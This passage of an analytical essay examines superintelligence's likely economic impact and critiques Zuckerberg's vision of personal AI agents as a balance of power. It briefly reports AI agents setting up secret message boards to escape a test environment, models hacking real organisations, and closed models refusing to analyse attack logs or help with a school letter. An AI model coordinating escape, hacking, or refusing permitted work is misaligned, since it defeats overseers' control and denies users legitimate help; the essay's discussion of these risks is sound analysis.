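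This may explain why Anthropic, despite such figures, has not found a sustained doubling in the speed of its research. In the safety report it published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic assessed the model against a "threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and did not conclude that it had been crossed. This is also the company's own judgement, and METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems and employs Cunningham, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and said the report overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before automating it completely.

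Other evidence suggests that AI is getting better at the parts of research that require judgement. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and the second measures how much OpenAI uses AI rather than how much it gains from it.

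A company could test this better by giving a new model to a random half of its research teams while the other half kept the old one. If the new model scored one point higher on the index, we could check whether the teams using it got 15 per cent more research done. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to run roughly this kind of experiment, but the main obstacle may be agreeing on how to measure the amount of research done.

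## Electricity, the printing press or ordinary software: comparing AI with past technologies

In *The Future is for Everyone*, his August 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg predicts that superintelligence will be "among the most important technologies in history". Near the end he calls it the most profound technological advance "we will see in our lifetimes". The second claim is easier to defend, because our lifetimes include the arrival of the internet but not of printing or electric power. In October 2026 Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, similarly called AI the "most consequential change" to the global economy in his lifetime and warned that the road ahead would be bumpy, according to Digital Journal's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy*.

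Warsh was talking about AI, which companies already use, so evidence from offices and factories can support or undermine his claim. Zuckerberg's claim is about machines that nobody has built, and it depends much more on arguments about what a superintelligence could do.

### Growth, breadth and irreversible change

A technology might be important because it speeds up economic growth, because nearly everyone uses it, or because it changes the world irreversibly. Suppose a household in 1450 spent 0.5 per cent of its income on books, and printing then cut the price of books by nine-tenths. The household could buy the same books and have an extra 0.45 per cent of its income to spend, which is a small gain. Printing ranks so high because it spread religious dissent and scientific results faster than the authorities could suppress them. Nuclear weapons add almost nothing to anyone's income, and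 only a few countries have them, but they permanently changed what a war can destroy. Nearly every office has spreadsheet software, yet few people would consider it as important as printing or nuclear weapons.

How we rank technologies depends on which kind of importance we mean. Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention we need to make is mainly about irreversible change, while most economists who study AI try to measure growth.

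### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if it is widely used and has lasting effects on growth. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave three tests: the technology spreads through most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts the industries that use it to invent things of their own. The electric motor passes all three. It made domestic refrigerators and portable power tools practical, and demand from their users helped pay for better motors and power stations.

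AI clearly passes the test of improving over time, since each year developers need only about a third as much computing power as the year before to train a model to the same level. It has also led to other inventions, such as programming tools and methods of designing drugs, though most of these are still at an early stage.

The evidence on breadth is mixed. In the Census Bureau's survey of American businesses, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. But the survey counts a firm that uses a chatbot to polish its emails the same as one that has reorganised itself around AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives earlier figures showing that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that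 it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. If AI made people a quarter more productive in those hours, total output would rise by about 0.1 to 0.9 per cent.

Passing the three tests shows what kind of technology AI is, but not how it ranks against others of that kind. The ranking depends partly on how we divide technologies up. If we treat AI as the latest stage of the computer, the computer's effects include AI's, and the computer may well outrank electricity. If we count them separately, the case for ranking either one above electricity is weaker.

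A superintelligence could pass every test almost by definition, because it could help nearly every industry and invent things for each one. Whether it spread through the economy would still depend on its price and on what its owner and the law allowed.

### Forty years of electric motors

Even a technology that passes all the tests can take decades to raise productivity. The best-known case is electricity, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity.

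Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity accelerated sharply only in the 1920s.

The delay came mostly from the factories. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Owners who first tried electricity often just replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but left the work much as it was. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories without heavy shafts in the ceiling, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These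 changes required new buildings, and architects and managers who knew how to plan them.

Owners could also have good reason to wait. Suppose an old factory costs $100 a day to run. A new electric one would cost $70 a day to run, plus $50 a day in interest and wear on the building and machines, or $120 in total. Anyone who has to build a factory anyway should choose electricity, but the owner of the old one should keep it until it wears out. If the new factory cost only $40 a day to run, its total would be $90, and the owner should scrap the old one immediately.

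So the lag can vary. If a new technology has a large enough advantage, it is worth abandoning working equipment early. AI also needs less new equipment at the start than electric motors did, because most offices already have computers and internet connections. But its users still have to reorganise their work, which was the slow part of electrification.

### AI as "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and to remain a tool that people can control without drastic new laws or technical breakthroughs.

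"Normal" is a misleading word for this view, because Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal too. Genewein and colleagues describe the "normal technology" outcome as one in which AI has effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, but Narayanan has compared AI to the Industrial Revolution. He did so in an interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), where Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity "still feels, in some senses, pretty abnormal". They disagree less about the size of the change than about what to call it. Mounk shares Narayanan's doubts about short timetables, recalling that in 2017 someone in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and predicted that robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months.

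The essay's main argument is that an advance in AI has to pass through several stages before it changes society, each with its own speed limit. The table gives Narayanan's AI examples beside the equivalent stages for electricity.

| Stage | Electricity | AI | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Alternating and direct current | Large language models | Hard research problems |
| Innovation | Motors and lamps | A code editor with AI built in | Turning a capability into a reliable product |
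| Early adoption | One large motor in place of the steam engine | Individuals making simple apps | Learning what the product is good for |
| Adaptation | Factories designed around small motors | Software tailored to each user | Changing organisations, habits and laws |

*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, adds that these stages feed back into one another, so developers learn what to invent next partly from what happens when people use their products. It contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in the relative isolation of its own laboratory.

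Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives examples of delay in the later stages. Nearly a year after AI companies released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose sharply when OpenAI made ChatGPT switch to them automatically. Institutions can take far longer than users to adopt new technology. American air traffic controllers still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are obvious.

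The guide also says that the view doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, interest in the essay rose. Its authors called this strange, because they predict slow effects even if the models improve quickly. A model that proves a famous theorem therefore doesn't refute their view. A large jump in national productivity soon after such a model appeared would be much stronger evidence against it.

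They also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that human ability comes less from our biology than from our mastery of tools, including AI, so the people AI is supposed to surpass become more capable as it improves. They also think few real tasks reward raw calculation as much as chess does. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because much of what decides an election is unpredictable.

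The blogger Scott Alexander replied that evolution did not shape the human brain for forecasting contests, so there is little reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their point. Their point about tools doesn't make every definition of superintelligence incoherent. Genewein and colleagues, for example, avoid a moving standard by limiting their experts to the tools of 2010. The argument about unpredictability is also stronger for elections than for engineering, where people may be much further from the limit of what a better designer could achieve.

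### Can AI do its own adapting?

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects that a gradual transformation can still be different in kind from earlier ones. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and nobody concludes from this that it resembled a better plough. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about speed therefore can't settle whether AI belongs with electricity or above it.

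The case for faster adoption is stronger for superintelligence in particular. Much of the lag in adopting electricity was the time people took to learn how to redesign factories around it. A superintelligence could plan the new factory itself, write the training course and draft the permit application. Suppose an industry takes 20 years to adapt, with 12 spent working out what to do and 8 spent on construction and official approval. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would cut the delay to 8 years. It might cut the delay further by running new companies, which wouldn't have old equipment or habits to replace.

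Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that many limits on AI are outside the system, so improving its design cannot remove them. That seems right for the eight years of building and approvals, at least while people keep control of the approvals, but the argument does not apply to the other twelve years.

AI may cause harm before society adapts to it. Derek Thompson, a journalist who accepts that AI's effects on jobs have so far looked normal, argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that its dangers do not look normal. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, agree that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption by organisations. A hospital may need years to introduce an AI system safely, but a criminal who wants to break into its network needs only the system. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that their case for AI spreading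 slowly therefore gives little reassurance about misuse. They would respond by strengthening society's defences, and they think a ban on releasing certain models would have serious drawbacks and be hard to enforce, because rivals can match the leading models within months.

Narayanan also made an exception to the argument explicit in a July 2026 keynote talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example, whereas the 2025 guide had said the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. He still thinks that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. In a later note on Anthropic's figures for automated research, he wrote that AI could do every task that people can specify and still leave them essential work between the tasks. He thinks human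 control could break down in a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, and he considers such a loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or computing power.

With this exception, the "normal technology" view and Zuckerberg's prediction are compatible. Narayanan's framework covers AI as long as people are still involved in improving it. Most arguments that superintelligence would matter more than electricity rest on the assumption that AI will eventually improve without them.

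### Expert rankings and growth forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, has asked a panel to compare AI's effect on society by 2040 with a scale of earlier technologies. The panel, launched in 2025, had 339 experts drawn from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy research.

| Place on the scale | Examples | What the experts predicted |
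|---|---|---|
| Technology of the millennium, or higher | Printing press, Industrial Revolution | 32 per cent chance |
| Technology of the century | Electricity, cars | The median expert's prediction |
| Technology of the year, or lower | Virtual-reality headset | 15 per cent chance |

Anyone who ranks electricity among the most important technologies in history could cite the median answer in support of Zuckerberg. But the question covers whatever AI exists by 2040, so the 32 per cent presumably includes some chance that superintelligence will have arrived. It doesn't measure how highly the experts would rank superintelligence if they knew it was coming. The experts also had to decide for themselves how to weigh growth against other kinds of importance, and people who chose to work on AI may be inclined to think it matters.

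Some economic forecasts are much more modest. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group of economists at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would make the American economy 1.5 per cent larger by 2035 than it would otherwise be, and 3.7 per cent larger by 2075. If the economy normally grows by 2 per cent a year, 1.5 per cent is about nine months of growth.

One of the lower estimates comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks for which companies could profitably use AI within that time, about 4.6 per cent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14.4 per cent.

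Every input to that calculation could be wrong, and AI has improved a great deal since 2024. If AI could halve the cost of half of all tasks, the same multiplication would give 25 per cent, although the method is reliable only for small changes. The method also counts only savings on work that people already do, so it would miss a new cancer drug or an AI system that made research faster. Forecasts of this type may be reasonable for today's AI but of little use for predicting the effects of a machine that far surpasses every scientist.

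### Did each advance leave more people better off?

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg also uses history to argue that superintelligence will turn out well. He writes that people have feared being left behind by every transformative advance, and that each time more of them came to share "greater prosperity, health, and freedom". His main example is farming. He says that 90 per cent of people were farmers growing food to survive before the Industrial Revolution, and that technology gradually freed most of them for other pursuits.

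The figure is roughly right for the United States in 1790 but not for England, where the Industrial Revolution began. Fewer than half of English workers were in farming by 1750. But the long-run trend is real. People in industrial countries live much longer and have far more to spend than their ancestors did in 1750.

It took a long time for ordinary workers to share in this. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent, or about 0.2 per cent a year. Someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 in 1840, so "each time" leaves out most of the people who lived through the change. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent.

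Some inventions made large numbers of people worse off. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, separated cotton fibre from seed much more quickly and made cotton so profitable that planters spread slavery across the American South. The United States had about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and almost four million in 1860.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that technology does not guarantee shared gains. British workers gained more in the later nineteenth century partly because new industries created new tasks for them, and partly because they formed unions and won the vote, which helped them claim a share. On this account, past technologies turned out well when people had the means to secure a good outcome, and we can't predict from the record what will happen if they lack those means.

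The record is also short. Suppose we count 24 transformative technologies and accept that all of them eventually left people better off. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance that an unbroken run continues, gives a 25/26 chance that the next one will too, or about a 4 per cent chance that it won't. That is a large risk when everyone's future is at stake, and the rule assumes that the next technology resembles the earlier ones. The list also can't include a technology that caused human extinction, because no one would be left to write it.

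Superintelligence may differ from the earlier cases in its effect on workers' bargaining power, which Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise. Factory owners had to bargain with workers because they could not run the factory without them. If machines could do nearly all the work more cheaply, a strike would no longer threaten employers. Employers might still need people for some tasks, and voters could still tax the owners of the machines, but wages would no longer rise simply because the machines were productive.

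Zuckerberg partly accepts that the outcome isn't automatic. He expects a much harder transition if the companies focused on automating office work take the lead, and a better one if everyone has a superintelligence that expands what they can do.

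## Zuckerberg's standard: power in the hands of individuals

Zuckerberg hopes superintelligence will leave people better off, but he thinks this depends on individuals directing it. In his view, things will have gone well if the balance of power favours individuals over companies, governments and the machines. He developed this view in three texts over about a year.

### From a letter to a manifesto

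The idea first appeared in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter Meta published on 30 July 2025. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would give everyone a superintelligent agent that helps its owner pursue their own goals. He contrasted this plan with that of unnamed rivals, who he said wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". At this stage he presented personal power as a benefit of superintelligence, not as a way to make it safe. He expected new safety problems and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

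Zuckerberg made the claim about safety a year later, on 28 July 2026, in his Wall Street Journal article *The AI Future Is for Everyone*. It sets out three principles: individual empowerment is the source of prosperity, invention is the main purpose of superintelligence, and a balance of power is the foundation of safety. He made a partial exception for biological risks, where he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on how to deploy powerful models, as the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reported.

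The 6,500-word essay that Meta published on 10 August applies the same three principles to jobs, data centres, government surveillance, competition with China and AI that improves itself. It also contains Zuckerberg's fullest account of what an agent owes its user.

### The argument

Zuckerberg doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People disagree about what makes a good life, and no single answer is right for everyone.
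2. A single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. Each person should therefore have a superintelligence and decide what it works on.
4. People with such agents would compete with and check one another, and would also check companies and governments, so nobody could dominate the rest.
5. Distributing superintelligence widely is therefore both the fairest policy and the safest.

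Step 1 is easy to accept if it means only that people disagree, which is all the argument needs. Step 2 is weaker, because one system can serve people who want different things. One telephone network carries the calls of rival political parties, and one superintelligence could plan a vegan dinner for one household and a barbecue for the next. It would fail to satisfy everyone only when people wanted incompatible things. Suppose half of a village wants a bypass and the other half wants to keep the wood that stands in its way. A single superintelligence couldn't satisfy both halves, but neither could a thousand personal agents, and the villagers would still need a vote, a court or a bargain. So the first three steps make a good case for personal direction in matters that mostly affect the person choosing, but a much weaker one in matters that people have to settle together.

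Someone could also accept all of this and reject step 4. They might want personal agents for the sake of freedom but think that safety requires something else. Zuckerberg supports step 4 with thought experiments about lawyers, hackers and businesses, comparing a world where one party has superintelligence with one where everyone does. The trade publication PPC Land notes that he omits the cases in between, where nearly everyone has access but some people have far more than others. Those cases seem the most likely, since Meta plans to sell extra computing power to anyone who will pay for it.

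### Alignment with the user

Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue. Zuckerberg thinks an aligned agent should share "a person's goals and values, not our company's", within legal and safety limits. He complains that most AI companies use alignment to enforce their own values, and says that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

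Applying the limits requires some judgement from the company, because someone at Meta has to decide whether an agent should help its user write a misleading advertisement or hide savings from a spouse. But a company that restricts only what is illegal or dangerous would still leave its users much freer than one that refuses whatever its staff dislike.

The new definition doesn't make the technical problem easier, because engineers who can't reliably get a system to adopt their own chosen goals can't reliably get it to adopt a user's. According to a round-up of reactions written with AI assistance (Shimabukuro, 2026), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, complained that the essay contains almost nothing on how anyone would build such a mind's values.

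Zuckerberg argues that if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, the companies must have solved alignment, because people won't hand their private affairs to an agent they distrust. But people can trust an agent that isn't trustworthy. Scrutiny by billions of people would still be very valuable. Suppose an agent works against its user in one task out of ten million, and each user gives it 100 tasks a day. The average user would wait about 270 years to encounter a failure. A billion users would encounter 10,000 failures a day, and if the failures were visible, somebody would soon report one.

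That kind of testing can find only the failures that occur in everyday use. It provides little evidence of how agents would behave in a situation that none of the billion users had created, such as one where the agents had become powerful enough to ignore them.

### What would count as more power?

Zuckerberg gives no unit for individual power, no baseline to compare it with and no test that could show he had failed. He comes closest when he hopes for a future in which everyone has "a greater role in shaping the world than today", but he doesn't say how to measure the role people have today.

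Even that phrase has two meanings. A person's role could be their share of all the influence in the world, which can't grow for all eight billion people unless institutions or machines have a smaller share. It could also be their ability to get things done, which can grow for everyone at once. Zuckerberg also says that the people who keep criminals in check must always have more power than the criminals, so he doesn't want individuals to be stronger than the police. He never says how far the balance should favour individuals, or in which disputes.

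His promises suggest four things that we could measure.

| Reading of "individual power" | What we would count | What Zuckerberg promises | What the count could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | People who can use a powerful agent | Free versions for billions of people | Whether the agent helps them |
| What users can do | Goals people reach that they couldn't reach before | Tutors, new businesses, inventions | Whether someone can take the ability away |
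| Control over the agent | Decisions users can make without the company's permission | A private mode and some open-weight models | Whether the agent is any good |
| Share of computing | How much of the world's computing people direct | A "significant majority" | Which people direct it |

These measures can give different results. Suppose one company gives two billion people a free AI agent but can change its behaviour overnight, while another publishes a weaker model that ten million people run on their own computers. The free agent does far better on access and probably better on what users can do, but the published model does better on control. To say which company has given individuals more power, we would have to decide how much control matters relative to the other two.

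Access is the easiest measure to count but perhaps the least informative. In a Southeast Asian reply to Zuckerberg, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, access is only the starting point, because people also need infrastructure, skills and working institutions to benefit. A farmer whose agent designs a perfect irrigation system still can't build it if no bank will lend her the money for pipes.

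Measuring what users can do would detect that, but it would take more work. Researchers would have to ask users what they were trying to do, check whether they succeeded and estimate how well they would have done without the agent. They would also have to decide whether a baker who found a better recipe gained as much as a patient who found the right treatment.

The share of computing sounds more exact than the other three, but it depends on who counts as "people". If one trader directs a million agents and a million pensioners direct one each, people direct all the computing, but half of it serves the trader. Zuckerberg plans to sell computing beyond the free version through a "dynamic auction mechanism", which he says will put capacity to whatever use people collectively find most valuable. Auctions measure value by what people will pay, so if a trading firm bids $500 for an hour of computing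 and a patient can afford $20 to have her test results analysed, the firm gets the hour, however much the analysis matters to her. Brandtzaeg (2026) also objects, in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, that auctions follow purchasing power. The free version would reduce this problem, but Zuckerberg hasn't said how much computing it would include.

### A house in a company town

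Goertzel shares Zuckerberg's aim of spreading AI widely. His objection, which Shimabukuro quotes, is that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself. If every personal superintelligence runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licences, Meta gives people access but keeps the power. "This is home ownership in a company town," he writes. Residents of such a town own their houses, but the company still owns the waterworks, the road and the only shop.

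An incident in July 2026 showed why control over AI tools matters as well as access to them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack logs with closed commercial tools such as Claude Opus, but the tools treated the logs as potentially malicious. Hugging Face could use these tools but could not control how they responded. It then downloaded GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*.

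Meta offers three safeguards that bear on Goertzel's objection, and the private mode is the most limited. Zuckerberg promises that even Meta will not be able to see what a user shares with an agent in this mode, and compares it with WhatsApp's encryption. The comparison is loose because WhatsApp can deliver messages without reading them, but an agent has to process their contents. Meta would have to run the agent on the user's own device or on servers that hide the data from their operator. If this works, it gives people more power by protecting them from surveillance. But Meta could still raise the price, change the agent's behaviour or close the account.

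Open-weight models are a much better answer. Once someone has downloaded a model, the company that made it can't switch it off or quietly alter it. On the day the essay was published, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta had also promised to release the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2.

But Zuckerberg commits Meta to releasing only "some" models, and his policy has changed before. He championed open models before the warning in his 2025 letter, which Fortune read as a sign that Meta might scale back its releases (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, 2025). Meta did turn to proprietary, paid models before this partial return (Griffin and Wagner, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, 2026). A user who depended on the next open model would be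 relying on a decision that Meta can reverse.

A laptop can run a small free model, but the most capable ones need a data centre. In *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) argues that controlling computing power is as strong a tool of domination as keeping model weights secret, and that Zuckerberg ignores it. She notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing, and that Meta is trying to catch up with them. Someone who downloaded a very large model would probably have to rent machines from one of these companies. That is still better than depending on Meta alone, because the user could move the model to another provider.

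The remaining safeguard is Meta's board. Zuckerberg writes that nobody, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Meta is therefore giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. But shareholders elect the directors, and Zuckerberg holds roughly 61 per cent of the votes, according to a critical blog post, *The Man Who Cannot Be Overruled Wants to Talk About Balance* (2026). The board could slow him down and embarrass him by refusing, but he could replace its members.

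The board's new power also covers releases. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous thing a lab could do is train powerful models and keep them for itself, but nothing in the arrangement he describes would require the directors' approval for keeping a model private, and users have no vote in the arrangement.

A practical test of control would check whether users can do things the company would rather they didn't. For example, it could cover whether they can move everything the agent has learned about them to a rival's agent, refuse an update, and get an honest answer when they ask whether to cancel their subscription. Meta could publish the results for each agent it releases without settling any philosophical question about power.

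### One per cent of the world's computing

Zuckerberg describes how his whole plan could fail. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he writes, any lab that doesn't let its system use a lot of computing for self-improvement will fall behind. A system that does use it might learn to get 100 or more times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing, and become the single superintelligence he fears.

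The fraction could be very small. If the system has a share f of the world's computing and uses it 100 times as efficiently as everyone else, it outweighs the rest when 100f is greater than 1 − f, which means f must exceed 1/101, or just under 1 per cent.

Zuckerberg's remedy is for people to direct "the significant majority of intelligence" towards their own goals. He explains how to achieve this in terms of computing, but a share of computing may be very different from a share of intelligence. Suppose people direct 80 per cent of the world's computing and a self-improving system has the other 20. If the system becomes 100 times as efficient, it has the equivalent of 2,000 units of computing to the people's 80, and people direct less than 4 per cent of the intelligence. To keep their share of intelligence at 80 per cent, they would have to limit the system to about 0.25 per cent of the computing.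 By Zuckerberg's reasoning, a lab that accepted such a tight limit would lose to one that didn't.

The balance would recover if everyone else got the same improvement, because people would then direct 80 per cent of the intelligence again. Zuckerberg says AI companies copy innovations within months, and he hopes several labs might reach self-improvement at around the same time. The outcome depends more on how long the leader stays ahead than on how people divide up the chips. If the leading system's efficiency doubled every month, a rival three months behind would have an eighth of its efficiency. A system with its own aims might also have good reason to keep its methods secret.

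But Zuckerberg goes too far when he says that an AI that recursively improves itself is "by definition" advancing its own goals. People can set the goals of automated research and supervise it, as Anthropic says its staff do when Claude leads a project. This supports his case, because people could direct all computing, including the computing used for self-improvement. But those people would be employees of a few AI companies, and he wants to avoid that concentration of power.

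After the 2025 letter, the AI safety researcher Steven Adler had warned of a related problem, Futurism reported, in which competitors would overtake a company whose AI was limited to empowering people. If an agent takes a day to decide when it consults its owner and a second when it acts alone, a business that cares only about speed will let it act alone. In his passage on self-improvement, Zuckerberg accepts that competition puts this kind of pressure on AI companies. He asks them, together with cloud providers that share his aims, to build enough computing to compete and still serve individuals, but he doesn't say what would make them do so.

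### Harms that allow no second try

In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who holds power over AI and neglects whether anyone can control it. Newton cites recent cases in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI hacked real organisations during routine tests. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model had also hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared.

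This objection is stronger against Zuckerberg's plan than against his standard. He counts "AI itself" among the possible holders of too much power, so if machines took control from people, that would be a disaster by his standard. Counting users or free accounts would not reveal the disaster, at least at first, which is a strong reason not to read the standard as access alone. The dispute is about whether giving everyone an agent makes the disaster less likely.

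Zuckerberg thinks agents with different owners would watch and compete with one another. This safeguard works best if their failures are independent. Suppose five models each have a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that would make them turn on their users. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that all five models have one is 1 in 100,000. But if a billion personal agents are copies of the same model, the chance that all of them have the flaw is 10 per cent. Zuckerberg partly allows for this when he says that several labs should build models with different values. However, labs that learn from one another's models, a practice he defends, may also copy one another's flaws.

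Agents might also cooperate instead of checking each other. In the same edition of Platformer, Ella Markianos reports that OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate an escape from a test environment, and set them up again after OpenAI deleted them. Those agents worked inside one company's test and had no separate owners, so the case is only limited evidence about agents that belong to rivals. It does show that a large number of agents is not enough to create a check.

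Newton also complains that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would deal with "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. On biological risk, Zuckerberg wants labs to keep reducing the dangers in their models, and governments to control the physical materials and speed up new treatments. He notes that there are few precedents for judging how likely such an attack is, and says "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to appear.

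Waiting for examples is a good policy for frequent, limited harms. If a fraud cost 1,000 people their savings every year, a government would notice it within months and could try one remedy after another. An attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing ten million people also has an expected toll of 1,000 people a year, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance that it won't happen in the first ten years. Someone who waited for examples would conclude that the policy was working, because they would see no example until an attack killed ten million people.

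Controls on materials and faster vaccines would reduce the danger whether or not examples appear, so Zuckerberg has a partial answer. He also argues that restricting what individuals can do with AI concentrates power and slows medical research. Those harms are real, but a cautious government could delay a dangerous capability for a year and give it to everyone later, while it could not reverse a pandemic. Zuckerberg resists delays mainly because he thinks even a one-month delay could end America's lead over China.

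### What Meta stands to gain

The policies Zuckerberg recommends would help his company. Platformer lists faster approval of data centres, which Meta is building, and export controls on chips, which hold back the Chinese companies whose open models compete with Meta's. It also lists looser limits on training data, over which Meta faces lawsuits, and legal protection for distillation (training one model on another's output), which would let Meta learn from the leading labs. The Indian Express noted that Meta had also begun to sell its new models.

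None of this shows that the argument is wrong. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) defends decentralised AI but says, in the rest of its headline, that Zuckerberg is the last person readers should trust to deliver it. His critics may have interests too. A company that sells access to closed models gains if governments restrict open ones, and Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Neither side's interests determine whether a single system can serve people with opposing values, or whether 1 per cent of the world's computing could outweigh the rest.

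Meta's interests matter more when we judge its promises than its arguments, because readers can check the logic of step 2 themselves but can't inspect an agent that Meta hasn't released. PPC Land found that the essay never mentions advertising, which brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue. An agent that knows its user's health, finances and friendships could use that knowledge to give exceptionally good advice, or to sell things exceptionally well. Outside testers could ask it to recommend running shoes a few thousand times and see whether brands that advertise with Meta come up more often than their quality and price would explain.

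## Putting a number on human power: Heitzig and Potham's measure

Zuckerberg says superintelligence should give individuals more power, but he offers no unit for measuring it. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, have proposed measuring it in bits. Roughly, a person who can choose freely between two outcomes has one bit of power, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds another bit. They designed the measure as a goal for AI systems to pursue, but in principle we could also use it to check whether an AI system has made people more powerful. The measure draws on two earlier ideas, one from economics and one from computer science.

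### Counting options

The simplest way to measure freedom is to count options. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible rules has to do exactly that:

1. Two people who each have only one option are equally free, whatever those options are.
2. Someone who can choose between two options is freer than someone who has only one of them.
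3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which menu gives more freedom.

If one person can only take the bus to work and another can only walk, the first rule says they are equally free. If each of them then gets a bicycle, they are still equally free by the third rule, so a bus and a bicycle offer as much freedom as walking and a bicycle. We can swap the bicycle for a train in the same way, and keep swapping options to show that all menus of two options offer equal freedom. The same steps show this for longer menus of equal length, and the second rule ranks longer menus above shorter ones.

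Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting options a "naive principle". It oddly treats a red bus and a blue bus as offering as much freedom as a bus and a train. Klemisch-Ahlert's *Freedom of choice* (1993) compared counting with a ranking by how wide a range the options cover, which would put the bus and the train ahead.

The economist Amartya Sen objects that options also differ in worth. A choice among three good jobs surely gives someone more freedom than a choice among three terrible ones. Sen replied to Pattanaik and Xu, among others, in the same issue of the journal (*Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*). He had already developed an alternative, the capability approach, which judges a society by what people are "actually able to do and be" (Tax Research UK, *The economic questions the Amartya Sen question*, 2025). A fasting person and a starving person may eat the same amount, but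 only the fasting person could have eaten more. But somebody has to decide which abilities matter and how much.

### Actions that make a perceptible difference

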